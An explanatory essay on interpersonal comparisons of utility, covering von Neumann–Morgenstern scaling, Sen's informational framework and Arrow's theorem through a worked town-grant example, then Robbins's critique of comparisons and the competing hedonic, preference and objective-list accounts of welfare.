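# Comparing and scaling different people's utilities so that they can be added

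## What a utility number says and what adding two people's numbers requires

Interpersonal comparison of utility means judging one person's welfare, or a change in it, against another person's. Economists and philosophers need such comparisons whenever a decision helps some people and harms others. Utilitarians, following the doctrine Jeremy Bentham popularized in the eighteenth century, assign a number to how well each person fares under each option, add up the numbers, and choose the option with the largest total. The addition makes sense only if a unit on one person's scale counts for as much as a unit on another's. Preferences, the usual evidence for utility, are not enough to establish this, and economists and philosophers have proposed many ways of finding or building a common scale.

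In modern economics, a utility function represents a person's preferences with numbers, but some writers use the term for a measure of the person's welfare instead. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) do so in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* because people who are misinformed, irrational or altruistic may prefer something other than what is best for them. The problem of scale arises under both definitions.

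### From rankings to lotteries

Suppose a town has money for one project: a park, a pool or a library. Ana, a resident, likes the park best and the library least. The numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 10, 0, or any other three numbers in the same order. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers carries information, not the size of the gaps between them.

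John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used risk to give the gaps a meaning. Suppose we assign 100 to Ana's park and 0 to her library. We then offer her a choice between the pool for certain and a lottery that yields the park with probability *p* and the library otherwise, and raise *p* until she is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.10, the pool gets 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10. If her preferences between lotteries meet some consistency conditions, numbers found this way represent all of those preferences, in the sense that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

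The analyst's choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary. With 250 and 50 instead, the same answer from Ana would have put the pool at 0.10 × 250 + 0.90 × 50 = 70. Each new number is twice the old one plus 50, the same kind of change as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. In general, replacing *u* by *a*·*u* + *b* turns a lottery's expected utility *E* into *a*·*E* + *b*, because the probabilities add up to one. If *a* is positive, the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

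Other changes do not preserve her preferences. Squaring Ana's numbers gives 10,000, 100 and 0, which keeps the ranking of the projects but not her preferences over gambles. A gamble with a 5% chance of the park and a 95% chance of the library had an expected utility of 5, below the pool's 10. After squaring, its expected utility is 500, above the pool's 100, which contradicts what Ana told the analyst. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is therefore fixed except for its zero and its unit, and the ratios of the differences between one person's utilities are meaningful. Ana's step from pool to park is nine times her step from library to pool on every admissible scale.

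### The grant example

Two more residents, Ben and Cleo, go through the same procedure, each on a scale of their own.

| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 55 |
| Cleo | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 110 | 155 |

The park has the largest total. Multiplying only Ben's numbers by 3 changes the totals to 160 for the park, 310 for the pool and 265 for the library, so the pool wins. Multiplying only Cleo's numbers by 2 instead changes them to 220, 110 and 255, so the library wins. Neither change alters anyone's preferences over the projects or over lotteries between them. Even multiplying Ben's numbers by 1.1 puts the library ahead of the park, by 160.5 to 160.

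Tripling Ben's numbers has the same effect on the total as counting him three times. A person's social weight is the number their utility is multiplied by before the utilities are added. Anyone who adds the numbers in the table unchanged has chosen equal weights for three scales whose units came from unrelated conventions.

### Levels and units

Adding a constant to one person's numbers doesn't change how the projects rank. If Ana gets 50 extra points under every project, each total rises by 50 and the park still leads by 5. The ranking depends on the relative sizes of people's gains and losses, not on who is better off than whom.

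Level comparisons and unit comparisons are separate kinds of judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a formula for each. If *W*ᵢ(*x*) is the welfare of person *i* under option *x*, a level comparison has the form *W*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *W*ⱼ(*y*), which means that person *i* is at least as well off under *x* as person *j* is under *y*. A unit comparison gives the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's, (*W*ᵢ(*x*₁) − *W*ᵢ(*y*₁)) / (*W*ⱼ(*x*₂) − *W*ⱼ(*y*₂)) = λ. People can easily be sure of one kind of comparison and unsure of the other. Most would say that a healthy millionaire is better off than a sick pauper, but many of them would hesitate to say which of the two would enjoy a concert more.

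Some rules require welfare levels to be comparable between people, whereas adding utilities requires only comparable units. Maximin ranks options by the welfare of whoever is worst off under each. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the next worst off, and so on up. In the grant example, the lowest figure is 0 under all three projects, so they tie under maximin. The park ranks first under leximin because its second-lowest figure is 60, against 10 for the pool and 55 for the library. Adding the 50 points to Ana's row raises the library's lowest figure to 50 and leaves the other two at 0, so the library ranks first under both rules, although the ranking by totals is unchanged.

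Knowing the order of gains and losses by size is enough to tell whether the sum rises when two people are affected, but larger groups need a good deal more information. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) makes this point with a case just like the choice between park and library. When we move from the library to the park, Ana gains 100, Ben loses 55 and Cleo loses 40. If we know only that Ana's gain is bigger than Ben's loss and that Ben's loss is bigger than Cleo's, we can't tell whether the two losses together exceed the gain. Comparisons involving further options can supply the missing magnitudes, if there are enough options to lay gaps end to end and measure one against another.

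### Which rules survive which rescalings

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, turned this into a general method in 1970. The first step is to specify which rescalings of a profile, the list of everyone's utility functions, leave the underlying facts unchanged. Any rule for ranking the options must then give the same ranking before and after such a rescaling. Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts later worked out which rules meet this requirement under which assumptions. Blackorby and colleagues apply the same test to single statements, counting a claim about utilities as meaningful if such rescalings never change whether it is true.

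| What the numbers record | Rescalings that leave the facts unchanged | Sum meaningful? | Maximin and leximin meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking only | Any increasing function, a different one for each person | No | No |
| Each person's ranking and relative gaps | *a*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ different for each person | No | No |
| Levels comparable between people | Any increasing function, the same one for everyone | No | Yes |
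| Units comparable between people | *a*·*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, with one *a* for everyone | Yes | No |
| Levels and units comparable | *a*·*u*ᵢ + *b*, with one *a* and one *b* for everyone | Yes | Yes |

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities constructed separately for each person belong in the second row. Tripling Ben's numbers is allowed in that row but not in the fourth, which is why the sum fails in the second row and passes in the fourth. For the third row, suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 0 and 9, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first policy has the larger sum, 9 against 8. Taking the square root of both people's utilities preserves every comparison of levels, but gives the second policy the larger sum, 4 against 3. Maximin ranks the second policy higher on both scales.

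Together with two further conditions, comparable units nearly force us to rank options by the sum of utilities. d'Aspremont (1994), in *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons*, proves that a complete ranking must be the ranking by totals if it respects comparable units, favours any change that benefits someone and harms no one (the strong Pareto condition), and ignores who has which number (anonymity). The main step shows that options with equal totals must tie. Suppose three people have utilities (20, 7, 13) under one option and (9, 30, 1) under another, both adding to 40. Anonymity lets us sort the lists into (7, 13, 20) and (1, 9, 30). Because only gains and losses matter, subtracting the same amount from a given position in both lists leaves their ranking unchanged. Subtracting the smaller entry at each position gives (6, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Sorting and subtracting again gives (0,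 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), which are identical once sorted, so the two options tie.

This result depends heavily on anonymity, the condition that swapping Ana's number for Ben's leaves the outcome equally good, which assumes that their units already count the same. Without that condition, Roberts reports, the family of weighted sums remains, and nothing in the informational assumption determines the weights. John Harsanyi reached weighted sums from premises about risk instead. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the conditions under which comparable levels leave leximin, rather than a sum, as the only rule.

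Even the last row of the table leaves out information one might want. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number, or adding the same number to everyone's, changes nothing, so a rule cannot take into account whether a whole society is miserable or flourishing. It also cannot become more averse to inequality as the inequality widens. In Roberts's example, a rule that ranks utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good must rank (6, 18) as equally good too. This is not a problem for utilitarians and followers of maximin, because their attitude to inequality never varies, but people with views in between need a richer scale.

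The table also does not show which row is true. In *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) acknowledge that an observer has to choose comparable utility functions for everyone before the theory starts, and that others need not agree with the choice.

### Why intensity within each person is not enough

Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose 1951 book founded the field, allowed only rankings as inputs (the first row) because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard form of his theorem, which concerns rules that turn every possible combination of a finite group's rankings of three or more options into a single social ranking. No such rule can do all three of the following: respect every unanimous strict preference, rank each pair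 of options solely by how people rank that pair, and avoid a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

In the grant example, majority voting produces a cycle: Ana and Cleo prefer the park to the pool, Ana and Ben prefer the pool to the library, and Ben and Cleo prefer the library to the park. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each project is one resident's favourite, another's second choice and another's last, so the rankings alone give no reason to choose one over the others.

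Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is taken into account, if the zero and the unit of each person's scale remain arbitrary. The lotteries measured this strength, showing that Ana's second choice is only a tenth of the way up from her worst project to her best, while Cleo's is six tenths of the way up, but this information is not enough to escape the impossibility.

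The reason is that measuring intensity takes three options. Ana's gap of 90 between the park and the pool means something only when compared with another gap, such as the one between the pool and the library, and Arrow's condition on pairs doesn't allow a rule to use the library when ranking the park and the pool. Blackorby and Bossert turn this into a short proof. Any change to two numbers that keeps their order can also be made by changing the zero and unit. For example, squaring Ana's 100 and 10 gives 10,000 and 100, and so does multiplying them by 110 and subtracting 1,000. The two formulas give different results for the library, since squaring leaves its 0 unchanged and the other formula turns it into −1,000, but the rule can't use the library. A rule that must ignore changes of zero and unit must therefore, on any pair, ignore every change that keeps the order, which puts it back in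 the first row of the table.

Anyone who wants to use intensities therefore has two broad approaches available. They can take comparisons between people from some outside source, or they can give up the condition on pairs and let the full set of options determine each person's scale, as normalization rules do. Under the second approach, adding or removing an option can change the ranking of the others. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that comparisons produced as a by-product of a voting procedure are fit for judging welfare.

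A group can also meet Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, without measuring how strongly people prefer one option to another. People grade each option with words such as "good" or "poor", and the group ranks the options by their median grade. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone, which amounts to comparing levels of utility between people. If people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

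### Rough comparisons

People's utilities can be roughly comparable even without an exact common scale. In Sen's example, few people doubt that the emperor Nero's pleasure in the burning of Rome was smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans, though no one can say exactly how to convert his units of utility into theirs. As Roberts sets it out, Sen proposes bounding the ratio between any two people's units and ranking one option above another only if its total is higher for every set of units within the bounds.

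The method gives the town a definite but partial answer. Suppose the figures in the table are roughly on a common scale, so that correcting them would never require multiplying one resident's numbers by more than 1.4 times the factor for another's. The park and the library then both beat the pool, whatever the exact factors within that limit, so the town can rule out the pool. The totals do not settle the choice between the park and the library. Choosing the park over the library gains Ana 100 and loses other residents a combined 95, so the park is sure to win only if no resident's factor exceeds another's by more than about 5%.

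## Robbins's argument that comparisons are not scientific

In the early twentieth century, most English economists treated comparisons between people as an ordinary part of economics and used them to argue for redistribution. They reasoned that a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production doesn't fall much. Arthur Pigou, who made welfare economics a separate field, relied on such comparisons. Lionel Robbins, a young professor at the London School of Economics, attacked this reasoning in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that economic science could not show that redistribution raised total satisfaction, though he did not claim that redistribution was bad.

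### The step from one person to two

The argument for redistribution starts from the law of diminishing marginal utility: the more someone has of a thing, the less they value one more unit of it. Applied to income, the law implies that a person values an extra pound less as they grow richer. Economists then inferred that an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, so transferring a pound from the rich man to the poor man raises total utility.

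Robbins objected to that inference because the law relates the value a rich man puts on a pound only to the value he would put on it if he were poor, not to the value anyone else puts on it.

Suppose a person's satisfaction from an income of *y* pounds is *k* × ln(*y*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is the person's capacity for satisfaction. Each extra pound then adds less than the one before, whatever positive number *k* is, so the law of diminishing marginal utility holds for everyone. Now take £100 from someone with £10,000 and give it to someone with £1,000. If *k* is 1 for both, the rich person loses 0.010 and the poor person gains 0.095, so total satisfaction rises. If *k* is 10 for the rich person and 1 for the poor person, the loss is 0.101 and the total falls. The total falls whenever the rich person's capacity is more than about 9.5 times the poor person's, and the law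 puts no limit on that ratio.

Francis Edgeworth, an economist two generations older than Robbins, accepted diminishing marginal utility but thought that some people had a greater capacity for happiness than others. Drakopoulos (1989) recounts in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that this belief kept Edgeworth from concluding that equal incomes maximize welfare, and was his main reason for rejecting progressive taxation in his early work.

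### Why no observation settles the dispute

William Stanley Jevons, one of the economists who introduced marginal utility, had described the difficulty in 1871, in a passage reprinted in *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016). He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another, and that if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling, nobody could ever discover it. In modern terms, he was multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant, which leaves all of that person's choices unchanged.

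Robbins contrasted two kinds of disagreement. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000, asking does not help, because A and B may each insist that they are more satisfied. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither A nor B can use introspection to observe the other's mind.

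Robbins admitted that people compare each other's satisfaction every day, but they make different assumptions when they do, and he took this as a sign that the assumptions were conventions. Western democracies assume for some purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins wrote that if a visitor from another civilization claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could laugh at him or lose our tempers, but we could not prove him wrong.

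In 1938 Robbins told a more famous version, which he remembered reading somewhere. An official in India had tried to explain Bentham's utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but could not see how to settle his disagreement with him by the methods economists used to settle other questions.

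### What Robbins was willing to assume

The Brahmin story comes from Robbins's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), a short reply to the economist Roy Harrod, in which he called the practical implications of their differences very slender. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the main passages. Robbins called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations that do not treat people as equals are usually "morally revolting". He wanted economists to conclude only that the transfer raises social welfare *if* people have equal capacity for satisfaction. He thought this assumption came from outside economics and had an ethical justification, but he agreed with his opponents that economists should make it and work out what follows.

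Some of this was already in the 1932 book, where Robbins allowed that people could defend the assumption on grounds of convenience or ultimate values. But he also stated flatly that there was no way of comparing different people's satisfactions and that the part of public finance dealing with "social utility" had to go. In the 1935 revision, he wrote that this work "must assume a different significance", and added that economists may adopt value judgements as postulates and ask what follows from them. He also changed his claim that introspection does not let A *discover* what is going on in B's mind to the claim that it does not let A *measure* it, which is much easier to defend.

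### Price theory without comparisons

Robbins could give up comparisons with little effect on the rest of economics because the theory of prices no longer relied on them. To explain why someone buys a loaf for sixpence, an economist needs to know that the buyer prefers the loaf to the sixpence and that the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf, but not which of them gains more, since that makes no difference to the trade.

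Vilfredo Pareto had argued that economists could replace measurable utility with a scale of preferences, and John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on that basis in 1934. A shopper choosing between bread and tea adjusts how much she buys of each until the rate at which she is just willing to swap one for the other equals the ratio of their prices. That rate is the ratio of her two marginal utilities. Replacing her utility function *u* with any increasing function *f*(*u*) multiplies both marginal utilities by the same number, *f*′(*u*), which cancels out of the ratio. What she buys therefore depends only on how she ranks the combinations of bread and tea.

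This change undermined an earlier step in the redistribution argument than the one Robbins attacked. The formulas ln(*y*) and *y*² rank all positive incomes in the same order, but marginal utility falls with income under the first and rises under the second. If only the ranking is real, an economist cannot say whether the marginal utility of income diminishes even for one person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later offered a way to answer that question for an individual by using lotteries, but their method did not help with comparisons between people.

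Economists found it harder to do without comparisons outside price theory. In a passage quoted by Levy and Peart, Hicks suggested that the older theories of taxation could survive as a special case that depended on an ethical postulate, which is close to the status Robbins gave them. Levy and Peart think that economic theory explains less of what people do when it leaves out comparisons, because people weigh others' gains against their own when they give presents or bargain generously.

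### How the position hardened

From 1939, Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, both former members of Robbins's circle in London, developed a "new welfare economics" that tried to avoid comparisons, partly by asking whether those who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. Later economists often stated the prohibition more bluntly than Robbins had. Drakopoulos quotes a widely used 1971 textbook in which Henderson and Quandt say that comparisons "are not possible", without mentioning an ethical assumption that would permit them. According to *On Ethics and Economics* in the London Review of Books, economists treated it as dogma for several decades that nobody could compare one person's good with another's, even in principle. In a more recent survey, *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, Drakopoulos (2022) finds that most economists still reject comparisons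 as value judgements, although the usual justifications for progressive taxation and social insurance depend on them.

Writers disagree about how much of this to blame on Robbins. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the whole profession that comparisons were "meaningless". Mises Wire calls this a myth and cites the 1938 paper. Its publisher, the Mises Institute, promotes a school of economics that does want to ban comparisons, so it had no obvious motive for making Robbins seem more moderate. Robbins's 1932 book also counts against Putnam's claim, because it says the redistribution argument rests on assumptions which, "whether they are true or false", nobody can ever verify, and a meaningless statement could not be true or false.

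Robbins and some later interpreters thought that the hostile reviews of the 1930s came mostly from misunderstanding. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, argues that many of the reviewers understood Robbins well enough and disagreed with him about whether economics could or should be free of values. Robbins may well have had both opponents who understood his claim and followers who turned it into a stronger one.

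### Meaningless, unknowable or ethical

This debate involves three different claims about comparisons: that they have no meaning, that nobody can know whether they are true, and that they are value judgements. An argument for one often does not support the others.

Pareto said that a sum of different people's ophelimity, his word for utility, has no meaning. He was right if utility is only a number that represents one person's preferences. Robbins, however, was writing about satisfaction. It makes sense to say that a woman with a kidney stone is in more pain than a man with a mild headache, whether or not anyone can prove it. A strict positivist would reply that a statement has no factual content if no observation could count for or against it. On that view, whether the comparison has factual content depends on whether any observation could be evidence about it, which is a question about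 knowledge.

#### Other minds

The usual reply to Robbins is that if nobody can know how different people's satisfactions compare, we should also doubt whether other people have minds at all. Independent Indian's *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) calls his scepticism a form of solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. We never observe another person's pain directly, but we infer that they are in pain, and roughly how bad it is, from what they say and do and what has happened to them. The economist Ian Little argued in 1950 that this makes comparisons of satisfaction ordinary judgements of fact.

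Jevons accepted that other people had feelings but doubted that anyone could find the ratio between their feelings and his own. Harsanyi answered this doubt in 1955. He argued that if two people are alike in every relevant respect we can observe, it is bad scientific method to assume a hidden difference between them. Supposing that one person's feelings are a thousand times stronger than the other's, with no observable sign of it, assumes such a difference.

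This answers Jevons well, but it does not give us a scale. Real people differ in upbringing, health and temperament, and someone has to decide which differences are relevant and how much each matters. In the grant example, we might reasonably conclude that Ana does not feel everything a thousand times as strongly as Ben. But a 10% correction to Ben's numbers would change which project wins, and no one can tell by watching them whether that correction is right.

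We can also sometimes reach a conclusion without knowing people's capacities. Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that if we have no idea who has the greater capacity for satisfaction, equal incomes give the highest *expected* total. In the £100 transfer, suppose one person has a capacity of 10 and the other 1, and each is equally likely to have the greater capacity. Each then has an expected capacity of 5.5, so the expected gain is 5.5 × 0.095, or about 0.52, and the expected loss is 5.5 × 0.010, or about 0.06. The Brahmin would reject the equal odds, but he would then need evidence that his capacity is greater.

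#### Earlier and later selves

Another objection, from a reader's comment on the economics site Econlib (2015), is that the arguments against comparing different people seem to apply equally to one person at different times. A man of 70 cannot directly compare his present enjoyment of £1,000 with the enjoyment he had at 20, because he has only a memory of the earlier enjoyment, which may be wrong. His choices do not settle the matter, because at 20 he might have spent the money on travel and at 70 he may wish he had saved it, just as A and B may disagree about who is more satisfied.

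Robbins can partly defend his position. Remembering an experience is better evidence than never having had it. A single preference ordering can also cover a person's whole life, so the young man's choice between travel and savings does reveal how he ranks them *at that time*. But if proof requires inspecting both feelings directly, comparisons between different times in one person's life fail too. Economists who accept memory as imperfect evidence therefore need some other reason to reject imperfect evidence about other people.

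#### Value judgements as premises

Robbins called comparisons normative because he thought they contain "an element of conventional valuation". But being hard to test doesn't make them normative. A guess at how many people sneezed in Rome on the day Caesar died is not an ethical opinion, even though nobody can now check it.

Part of the problem with Robbins's argument is that he moved between saying that A gets more satisfaction than B and saying that A's preference is more *important* than B's. The second claim is a judgement about how much each should count. The town needs evidence if it triples Ben's numbers because it thinks he feels three times as much as the scale suggests, but it needs a moral argument if it triples them because it thinks his feelings should count three times as much as other people's.

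Even if comparisons are value judgements, economists can still reason with them. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, points out that David Hume's principle, on which Robbins relied, only rules out deriving an "ought" from purely factual premises. An economist can still start with an "ought", such as that governments should try to maintain full employment, and combine it with facts about wages and prices. Economists can likewise assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, work out which taxes that assumption supports, check whether it fits the other principles a government claims to hold, and see how far the conclusions change if it is slightly wrong.

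If the Brahmin means that he feels ten times as much happiness as the untouchable, he is making a factual claim, and the similarity of their bodies and behaviour is evidence against it. If he means that his happiness matters ten times as much, measuring feelings won't refute him, but he has to say why caste should affect how much a person's happiness counts.

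## What is being compared: pleasure, satisfied preferences or objective goods

Robbins and his critics argued mostly about feelings, but many economists and philosophers do not think welfare is a feeling. Hedonists think people's lives go well to the extent that they contain pleasure rather than pain. Preference theorists think lives go well to the extent that people get what they prefer, whatever they feel about it. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Suppose someone says that building the park instead of the library helps Ana more than it hurts Ben. Which of these accounts is right determines what would make that claim true and what evidence would bear on it.

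### Pleasure

For a hedonist, the claim is true if the park adds more pleasure to Ana's life than it takes from Ben's. The amount of pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. If Ana would enjoy the park for 100 hours a year at an intensity of 3, and Ben would have enjoyed the library for 50 hours at an intensity of 4, she gains 300 units and he loses 200. The hours are easy to compare, but the calculation also assumes that intensity is a single quantity and that a 3 in Ana's mind is the same as a 3 in Ben's.

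A hot bath and a plate of hot chilli feel nothing alike, so it is hard to see what quantity of pleasure they could share. The philosopher Williams (2023) borrows an answer from Eden Lin, who treats pleasure as a separate feeling that attaches to a sensation or a belief. This would explain how two people can have the same taste sensation when only one of them enjoys it. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett maps such feelings along two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal. Excitement and relaxed happiness are both pleasant but differ a lot in arousal. A hedonist who thinks that arousal adds to the value of a pleasure therefore needs a way to weigh the two dimensions against each other, which Barrett's map does not provide.

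Williams assumes, without argument, that everyone shares the same space of possible feelings, much as we might assume that everyone sees the same range of colours. Feldman Barrett's work gives this some support. She thinks these feelings are blurry sensations of the state of one's own body, such as heart rate and hormone levels, and human bodies are much alike. But they are not identical, and a small difference could change the town's decision.

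List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, asks whether ideal evidence would settle how different people's utilities compare. Suppose we know all of Ana's and Ben's preferences, including those between lotteries, and have a physical measure, such as brain activity, that rises with the size of a person's gain. Ben's reading when he gets the library instead of the park is the same as Ana's when she gets the pool instead of the library. Their preferences between lotteries put Ben's gain at 55 units on his scale and Ana's at 10 on hers. If equal readings mean equal gains, 55 of Ben's units are worth 10 of Ana's, and Ana gains ten times as much from the park as Ben loses.

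But someone could insist that Ben feels ten times as much as Ana at every reading. His loss would then be as large as her gain, though every choice and reading would be the same. List concludes that the evidence settles the comparison only if we assume that everyone converts feelings into readings at the same rate. Some people think this assumption is true. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, takes a view of this kind, arguing that types of brain state correspond to types of attitude people have towards their own lives. Harsanyi defended the assumption as good scientific method, while sceptics see no reason to assume anything about the rates.

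List thinks that we can make comparisons even if the sceptics are right and there is no hidden fact to discover. He draws an analogy with the philosopher W. V. Quine's account of translation. If speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought that no evidence could decide between them. Translators choose "rabbit" because it is simpler, and we could likewise choose the simplest way of attributing feelings. The analogy shows that comparisons are possible, but it gives us less reason to accept them. A convention about feelings helps decide who gets the town's money, and the losers may want a better reason than simplicity, whereas nobody loses anything when a translator settles on "rabbit".

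### Satisfied preferences

Sevilla recounts that many utilitarians moved from pleasure to preferences because they thought the problem of knowing other minds was insoluble, whereas anyone can observe what people choose. On the preference view, the park helps Ana more than it hurts Ben if it moves her further up her preference ranking than it moves him down his.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks what it could mean for one person's preferences to be satisfied further than another's. He takes economists literally when they say that utility only represents preference, so a utility number shows only where an option stands in one person's ranking.

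Suppose first that we have only ordinal rankings, so that Ana's gain and Ben's loss have no size to compare. Counting how many options each of them ranks above and below the park doesn't let us compare its place in their rankings, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options. Once we include lotteries, there are infinitely many options above and below anything in the middle. Hausman adds that even a successful count would have no moral importance, since it would depend on how many alternatives each person happened to think of. We can therefore compare only whether each person ranks the park at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between.

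Philosophers call an observer's preference between being Ana with the park and being Ben with the library an extended preference. Asking for this preference does not help to compare Ana and Ben. If the observer would rather be Ana because she is better off, the observer has already made the comparison some other way.

Lotteries do give the gaps between options a size. If people's preferences set no limit on how good or bad things can get, the distances above and below any option are still infinite for everyone. But if Ana and Ben each have a best and a worst possible outcome, the zero-one rule scores the worst as 0 and the best as 1, and we can work out how far up that scale each of them is. Other writers had defended the rule as a fair way of treating people equally, but Hausman argues that preference theorists have to accept it whether or not it is fair.

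His argument concerns two people, Ira and Jill, who are both at the very bottom of their own rankings. Neither has any preferences satisfied, so anyone who says that Jill is worse off must be measuring something other than preference satisfaction. Now suppose Jill's preferences change to match Ira's while she stays at the bottom. She must now be exactly as badly off as Ira, and because her degree of satisfaction was zero throughout, she must have been exactly as badly off as him before the change too. The same reasoning applies to two people at the top of their rankings.

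Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options in one decision. If the difference between park and library is 0.02 of Ana's scale and 0.05 of Ben's, the park hurts him more than it helps her, even though her gain is 100 and his loss is 55 in the grant table.

The rule has implausible results. Sevilla imagines two men who each have their best option, though one is depressed and the other is happy. Under the rule, they are equally well off. Someone who bases welfare on choices alone can't reply that nobody would be depressed with their best option, because that is a claim about feelings. Hausman himself points out that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, since the top of their scale is higher and they are a smaller fraction of the way up, while people who are good at imagining misery count as better off. He does not defend these results.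 He argues that morality requires comparisons of welfare and that preference theorists can make them only by a rule that gets them wrong, so he concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), a critical note on Hausman's article, Weintraub argues that his arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She also argues that if we reject every account of welfare that gives ethically unacceptable comparisons, we will have to reject other plausible accounts too. Hedonism looks vulnerable, because a hedonist would often have to favour the Brahmin in Robbins's story if he really were ten times as capable of happiness as other people.

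### Strength of desire

Another way to resist Hausman is to base welfare on desires instead of preferences. Pruss (2025) imagines two people who both have the same preference for a brownie over ice cream, but one of them may want the brownie much more. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that the conceptual problem with comparing satisfied preferences doesn't arise for satisfied desires. He claims only that we can compare a limited range of desires objectively, though he is optimistic about extending that range.

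We may be able to compare only some desires if we judge a desire's strength by its effects, such as how much effort people make, how often they think about what they want, and how disappointed they are without it. If Ana's desire for the park has stronger effects than Ben's desire for the library in every respect, her desire is stronger. But if she thinks about the park more than he thinks about the library and makes less effort to get it, we can't say whose desire is stronger until we decide how much each effect counts.

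Donald Davidson argued in 1986 that we compare people's desires whenever we attribute desires to them. We can't observe a person's beliefs and desires separately, so we look for a combination that makes sense of what they say and do, and we rely on our own beliefs and values to judge what makes sense. On this view, we have already related their desires to ours before anyone asks for a comparison. Alvin Goldman suggested in 1995 that we make comparisons by simulation, imagining ourselves with another person's wants and circumstances and noticing how we react. Whether this justifies our comparisons depends on whether simulation is reliable, and therefore on how similarly people's minds work.

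Williams presents a hard case for views like Davidson's. Two men have had the same sensory experiences and make the same choices, but one hates almost everything and picks what he hates least, while the other loves almost everything and picks what he loves most. Both choose running over television. The second man surely wants to run more than the first does, but we can't tell this from their choices, because adding a constant to all of a man's desires doesn't change what he chooses. If we instead attribute to each man the desires it would be most reasonable for him to have, we give them both the same desires, which is also wrong.

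Williams's solution is to take feelings into account. A rational person's pleasure at believing that something is true should match how much they want it for its own sake, so the cheerful man's pleasure is evidence that his desires are stronger. This gives the right answer, but only because Williams assumes that feelings are comparable between people. Theorists who turned to preferences to avoid comparing feelings therefore have to compare them after all. Feelings can also mislead, since many people react more strongly to someone cutting into a queue than to climate change, even though they care far more about climate change. Williams regards this mismatch as irrational, but anyone using feelings as a measure still has to work out which ones to discount.

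We could instead fix the scale by stipulation. List suggests choosing two sets of circumstances, such as deprivation and having plenty, and treating each as equally good for everyone who is in it. Adler and Decancq (2021) describe a similar proposal by Adler in *Well-Being Measurement*. Each person's preferences between lotteries then determine where everything else falls on the scale. The calculation resembles the zero-one rule, except that the fixed points are the same circumstances for everyone, not each person's own best and worst. Choosing those circumstances requires a moral judgement.

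### Objective goods

For an objective-list theorist, the park helps Ana more than it hurts Ben if it adds more to the goods in her life than it takes from his. Adler and Decancq quote two different lists of these goods, one by John Finnis with life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion, and another by Guy Fletcher with achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Some of these goods are much easier to observe than feelings. A doctor can examine Ana's health, and a teacher can test what Ben has learned.

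The difficulty with objective goods is combining them. Suppose the park improves Ana's health by 4 points and costs Ben 6 points of knowledge. Ben loses more than Ana gains if both goods count equally, but less if health has more than 60% of the weight. Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory that determines how to combine the goods. The United Nations' Human Development Index is essentially an average of scores for different goods. Some researchers use statistical procedures, and the OECD lets visitors to its Better Life Index website choose weights for eleven aspects of life. Amartya Sen would leave the choice of goods to democratic discussion.

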